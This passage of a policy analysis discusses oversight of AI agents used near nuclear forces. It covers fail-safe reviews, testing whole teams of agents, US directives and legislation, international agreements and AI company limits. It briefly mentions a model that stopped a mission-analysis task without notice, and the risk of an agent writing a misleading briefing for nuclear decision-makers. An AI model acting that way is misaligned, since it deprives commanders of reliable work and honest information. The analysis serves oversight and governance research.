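A federal advisory committee issued its final report in 1992. *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, describes the unclassified parts. The committee had to consider two conflicting requirements: nobody should be able to use a nuclear weapon without authority, and the weapons should work promptly when the President orders their use. It examined coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea,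 and the Navy had them on its missile submarines by 1996 or 1997. It also studied devices that could destroy a missile after launch. Such a device could stop a missile launched by mistake, but an enemy that learned the code could use it to destroy missiles launched in genuine retaliation. Little is public about what became of the idea.

Congress ordered the second review in 2022. It covered nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it. The review ended in 2024, and its findings are not public. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that Congress has received a briefing on the review. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet received one, so the briefing may have come later.

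In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for fail-safe reviews covering AI in every nuclear-armed country. Isabelle Williams, who wrote it, argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough when AI already supports intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, and could shape how leaders interpret a warning. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed, that human judgement was central and that testers could adequately validate the technology. Williams thinks all three assumptions may no longer hold.

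The case for these reviews is strong, partly because a government can review its own forces without waiting for a treaty or trusting an opponent. NTI campaigned for the 2022 review and is not a neutral judge of the method, but the submarine locks show that a review can produce real change. For AI agents, reviews would have to be more frequent and broader in scope. Thirty years passed between the American reviews, while a software team may replace its models several times a year. The U.S. Code's *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system* already requires a yearly assessment of whether nuclear command could withstand a cyberattack, which is a better model for timing. Reviews should also cover nuclear-adjacent agents. A review limited to nuclear weapons, NC3 and warning could overlook the convoy's planning team, which belongs to a conventional headquarters.

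### Testing the whole team

To catch group failures such as the one in the naval base example, a test has to include the links between agents, the shared databases and the people who approve the plans. Testers also need to introduce faults deliberately. They could delay a message, put a wrong entry in a database or hide a line about nuclear missiles in an annex, and see whether the warning reaches the commander.

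If an update has reached some agents and not others, a team of five can run in $2^5 = 32$ combinations of old and new versions, and each additional agent doubles that number. At about 300 clean runs per combination, the same standard as in the missile-warning example, testers would need 9,600 runs. Computers can do that in simulation, but officers can't take part in 9,600 exercises. Freezing the versions during an operation and testing again before changing them would require far less testing.

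Realistic test conditions are harder to achieve. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a central problem for AI in nuclear decisions. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* examines Strategic Command's instruction for testing nuclear weapons and their command procedures, and concludes that the instruction's methods may overstate how reliable the system would be in wartime. In 2019 General John Hyten, who then led Strategic Command, said he was confident the system worked but didn't understand why or how.

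The Pentagon already requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic trials for any system, according to The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*. Whether agents are tested together depends on what officials count as the system. If they approve the intelligence agent, the planner and the critic as three products, each can pass while the combination remains untested. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* calls for purchasing standards on reliability and on how easily people can monitor such software. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, would evaluate not only the model but also how well people and AI work together under uncertainty.

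Some military trials come close to testing a team of agents. Task Force Lexington's cyber agents practise in a sandbox, and Swarm Forge requires that a swarm survive the loss of a member, which calls for a group test. Planning trials have a narrower aim. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which the AI system's task was to build courses of action. A good plan from such a trial doesn't show what happens when one agent fails silently.

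None of these trials, as publicly described, tests whether a conventional mission would alarm a nuclear power. Testers could add this without building anything new, by giving the agents a map with unmarked nuclear sites and having a separate team play the opponent. That team would see only what the opponent's sensors would see, and testers would ask it what it thinks is happening.

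## National rules and international agreements

None of the main American rules requires testing whether a conventional mission would alarm a nuclear power. Most rules on military AI, American or international, apply either to weapons that choose their own targets or to the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Neither kind covers an agent that plans a search for missile trucks.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires | Does it reach nuclear-adjacent agents? |
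|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The Pentagon | Human judgement over the use of force, and senior review of many autonomous weapons | Only if they are part of a weapon |
| Pentagon AI strategy (January 2026) | The Pentagon and, through contracts, its suppliers | Supplier consent to "any lawful use" | Yes, but it mainly removes limits |
| Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 (June 2026) | US national security agencies | Reliable and controllable AI | Yes, in general terms |
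| 2025 defence act, section 1638 | The US government, as a statement of policy | AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards | Hardly |
| 2026 defence act | The Pentagon | Reports on waivers, and a study of human override | Only through the study |
| Senate bill for 2027 | Nobody yet | No AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and new rules for military AI | Possibly, depending on definitions |
| US–China statement (2024) | Neither country in law | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
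| UN resolution on nuclear command (2025) | No country in law | Human control where nuclear command uses AI | Only inside nuclear command |
| Planned UN rules on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | Undecided | Depends on the definition |

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon first issued a policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. The current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but this does not require a human in the loop. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The Pentagon may build such weapons, but senior officials must approve many of them before development and again before fielding.

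A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected, doesn't need this review. If a planning agent proposes a truck as a target and an officer accepts, the missile that hits it can count as semi-autonomous even if the officer knew little about the truck.

The directive also excludes cyber tools, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. In the invented campaign, Blue's three agents together made Red fear a disarming strike. The air agent only proposed attacks on two radars, so it was planning software, not a weapon. The communications agent would be excluded if it used a cyber tool, though a jammer might be covered because the directive includes non-kinetic force. The vehicles following the submarines were unarmed. All three steps could therefore go ahead without a senior review under the directive.

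CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials read the directive as if it covered only the drone or missile, even though the software that commands many drones may be what selects the targets. It proposes extending the definition to any agent that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, whether in a munition or in command software. This would cover a swarm's orchestrator if it assigned targets by itself, but not an unarmed vehicle following a submarine or an agent that leaves final approval to an officer. CSIS also claims that its definition would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That category is much broader than the proposed wording supports, and it could include the intelligence agent in the convoy plan.

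Just Security recommends tightening the directive's definitions rather than overhauling it completely, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Clearer terms would help, but defining weapons more precisely would still leave out software that isn't a weapon.

Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report in which officials told a congressional watchdog that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. Extending a rule to planning agents would achieve little if their developers didn't always follow it closely either.

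### The January strategy and the June memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy that included Swarm Forge and Agent Network among its main projects. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the strategy also ordered the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the Pentagon would review its own earlier restraints. Lawfulness is a weak test near nuclear forces because legal actions can alarm a nuclear-armed state. For example, following a foreign submarine in international waters is generally legal, but it can make the submarine's owner fear that its second-strike force is vulnerable.

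President Trump followed this on 5 June with a memorandum to the national security agencies, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned its clients that the update could radically change the American approach. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December.

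The memorandum applies more widely than the directive. It requires all AI that the agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to correct it when needed. A planning agent must meet that standard even if it has no role in operating a weapon. But the public text doesn't set a minimum level of control or create an approval process like the one for autonomous weapons. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days. It would be sensible for those methods to require tests of whole teams of agents, though the memorandum doesn't mention such tests.

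The public text also doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but it cancels an earlier memorandum, NSM-25, and "associated guidance". The guidance issued with NSM-25 in 2024 had barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from the loop in actions critical to informing and carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use. The new memorandum therefore seems to have removed one of the clearest public American rules on the subject. A classified annex may have restored the rule, but other countries can't read it. Strategic Command made a similar promise in 2025, though a promise by one command is easier to change than a presidential rule.

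### What Congress has required

Section 1638 of the U.S. defence act for 2025, *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, is the main statutory language on AI and nuclear command. It declares that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards and names three: the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". It also describes AI as potentially useful for early warning and planning.

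The section refers to executing the President's decision but, unlike the 2024 guidance and Strategic Command's promise, not to informing it. An agent that wrote a misleading briefing would leave all three safeguards intact, because a person would still decide, send a genuine order and carry it out. The section is also a statement of policy, worded with "should", and it requires no inspections or reports and sets no penalty.

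The 2026 act concentrates on oversight. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when it waives Directive 3000.09 and to describe the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. This helps Congress oversee weapons, but a planning agent outside the directive needs no waiver, so the Pentagon would not have to report it under this section. The act also sets up a committee on advanced AI, which must assess how AI affects commanders' oversight of their missions and whether people can override it, DefenseScoop (2025) reports. The committee's work covers planning agents, but only to study them.

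The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed much more in its June 2026 draft of the act for 2027. Liang reports that systems would have to let operators supervise, intervene and take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. With such records, the military could no longer say it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part in a strike. The Pentagon would also keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If that database included planning agents, it could provide some of the missing evidence on how often teams of agents fail.

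The draft would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons in a separate bill, but the committee left it out. Under the draft, AI could therefore help choose the targets in a nuclear plan as long as a person decided whether to launch the weapons.

The draft requires the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that these systems work against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds, so much of this checking might not happen. The House committee's version calls for updating the existing policy and leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. Congress had not passed a final act by early December, and the launch ban was not yet law.

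### What nuclear-armed states have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement matters because China had said little on the question before, and the two countries agree on few nuclear issues. But it is a political commitment that does not define control or provide a way to check compliance. It covers only the decision itself, not the warning, briefing and conventional campaign that might precede it.

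In a joint paper in 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Russia's published doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for its president, but that doesn't settle how far software may shape the information the president receives. The public positions of India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are less specific than the 2022 paper.

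Governments can also use the same words to mean different things. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), found broad agreement that people must control nuclear decisions, but found that states had not clearly said which actions that covers. In China, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to the software used for command and control, while the American term includes the infrastructure for watching, planning, deciding and directing forces. If the two governments agreed to limit AI in nuclear command, the United States might think the agreement covered warning satellites while China thought it didn't.

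### At the United Nations

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which calls for human control and oversight of these systems. A large majority supported it, but the United States and Russia were among the few countries that voted against it. The United States had already endorsed human control, so it more likely voted against the resolution because nuclear powers don't want the Assembly, where most members have no nuclear weapons, to set standards for their command systems. The resolution isn't legally binding, so the vote mainly shows that the two governments will accept little outside scrutiny.

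Talks on autonomous weapons take place separately in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026, governments decided to begin developing rules. Members decide by consensus, so any of them, including the United States or Russia, could block a text.

The talks have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service points out. If the experts choose one like the Pentagon's, the new rules will not cover the agents that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Nuclear command also fits awkwardly in a treaty on conventional weapons. Su and colleagues suggest other places to discuss it, including the international summits on responsible military AI and Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, a forum where states with and without nuclear weapons meet.

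### Limits set by AI companies

Private contracts also restrict military AI. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon's response in February and March included labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Liang calls the response "unprecedented coercive actions" against an American technology firm.

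OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The terms it published allow all lawful uses, but bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The limit therefore depends on the Pentagon's own rules. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require human control in every case, and the Pentagon is rewriting it.

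The June memorandum strengthened the government's position by requiring agencies to make sure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. CSIS likewise thinks the military should own the software that coordinates its drones, partly to protect it from decisions by company executives.

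The government has a reasonable case. Elected leaders, unlike companies, answer to voters for military policy. A model that refused an order halfway through an operation could also be dangerous, especially if it stopped without notice, as one did in the tests of mission analysis. The rule against unapproved changes also has a safety benefit, because it should stop a supplier from quietly altering how its software classifies radars.

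Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and a supplier often knows its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. If the buyer can overrule every such judgement about reliability, it needs a strong testing office of its own. The Pentagon wants to shrink its existing testing office.

The dispute matters less for agents used near nuclear forces than its publicity suggests. Both of Anthropic's limits would still allow a model to summarise intelligence, draft courses of action or plan the pursuit of a submarine. Central Command used Claude for the Iran campaign through Maven, where people still formally approved targets. A company's limits also bind only its own customers, and an armed force that dislikes those limits can run a downloadable model instead.

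### What else could governments agree?

A binding ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would require little change from most nuclear states, because none is publicly known to allow this. It would still be worth having because officers and engineers could cite it if a leader ordered an automatic system, and a leader who wanted such a system to make threats more believable would have to break the ban openly. But the ban would not address the risk from a conventional campaign that looks like a disarming strike.

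A ban on using AI agents to hunt missile submarines or mobile launchers would address that danger directly, but governments would find it far harder to accept. A navy needs the same sensors to protect convoys from torpedoes, and it may have to follow a submarine for some time before it knows which kind it is. Governments could instead agree on areas that uncrewed vehicles should avoid. These areas would have to be large to avoid revealing where the submarines patrol, and that would interfere with ordinary operations.

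Shared definitions would require fewer resources than some other measures. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists some of the phrases now in use. Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Diplomats could argue about these phrases for years. A narrower question might be more productive, such as whether a person must read the original sensor reports before an AI summary reaches a leader. Governments could answer that without revealing their software.

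Notification agreements require states to tell each other what is happening, without restricting the agents themselves. One precedent is a 1971 agreement under which Washington and Moscow must tell each other at once if their warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if they see signs of interference with those systems or related communications, when the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty applies whether a person, a fault or an AI agent caused the interference. China is not a party, but a similar agreement with China could add a duty to report when a group of armed or surveillance drones has lost contact with its operators.

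A crisis channel lets leaders ask questions as well as report events, but the other side has to believe the answers. Suppose Red thinks there is a 20% chance that an intrusion by one of Blue's drones was an accident. Blue would always call to say so after an accident, but would also make the same claim after half of its deliberate intrusions. The call is then twice as likely after an accident, so it raises Red's estimate only to 33%. If Blue also pulls back its other drones, which it would do after 90% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate intrusions, the call and the withdrawal together are at least nine times as likely after an accident. Red's estimate then rises to at least 69%. A channel is therefore most useful when each side can back its words with actions the other can see. The withdrawal must not look like preparation for a strike, which is easier to ensure if the two governments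 have discussed it beforehand.

### Verification, secrecy and military disadvantage

The most serious objection to rules about software is that compliance is hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a program that waits for human approval may differ from one that doesn't by a single setting, which the owner can change after the inspectors leave. Records of past decisions would help only if the owner couldn't alter them or choose which ones the inspectors see. If one decision in 100 broke the rules, inspectors who checked 300 records at random would probably find a violation, but they might find none in 3,000 records picked by the owner.

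Secrecy makes rules about software even harder to verify, because a state that let a rival examine its warning software would be showing it where to attack. Secrecy is much less of an obstacle to verifying rules about conduct. A state doesn't need its rival's code to see that a drone has entered a closed area or that a vehicle is following a submarine, provided its own sensors detect it. The 1972 agreement between Washington and Moscow on incidents at sea set rules for how ships and aircraft should behave near one another, and it had no inspectors because each navy could see what the other did. Observing an action doesn't reveal whether an AI agent or an officer chose it, but that usually matters less to the side under threat than the action itself.

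The argument that restricting autonomy creates a military disadvantage is stronger against some rules than others. CSIS warns that the United States can't learn as fast as Russia by deliberating, because Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. But CSIS also says in the same paper that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a drone and that Russia has only come closest, so the gap may be smaller than the warning implies. A rule that required human approval of every interception could lead to deaths, because defenses against incoming drones and missiles have to act quickly. The need for speed is a much weaker reason to let software decide on a nuclear launch, especially for a country with a secure second-strike force.

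Limits on searching for an opponent's nuclear forces are the hardest case because they would mean giving up a real advantage. A country that could find the other side's launchers might limit the damage in a nuclear war. But the opponent would respond, and Su and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind can push a state to automate more of its nuclear forces or plan to launch on warning. One side's restraint might not calm that fear, since the other side couldn't be sure of it. A mutual limit on conduct that both sides can see would be easier to trust, though either could abandon it quickly once a war started.
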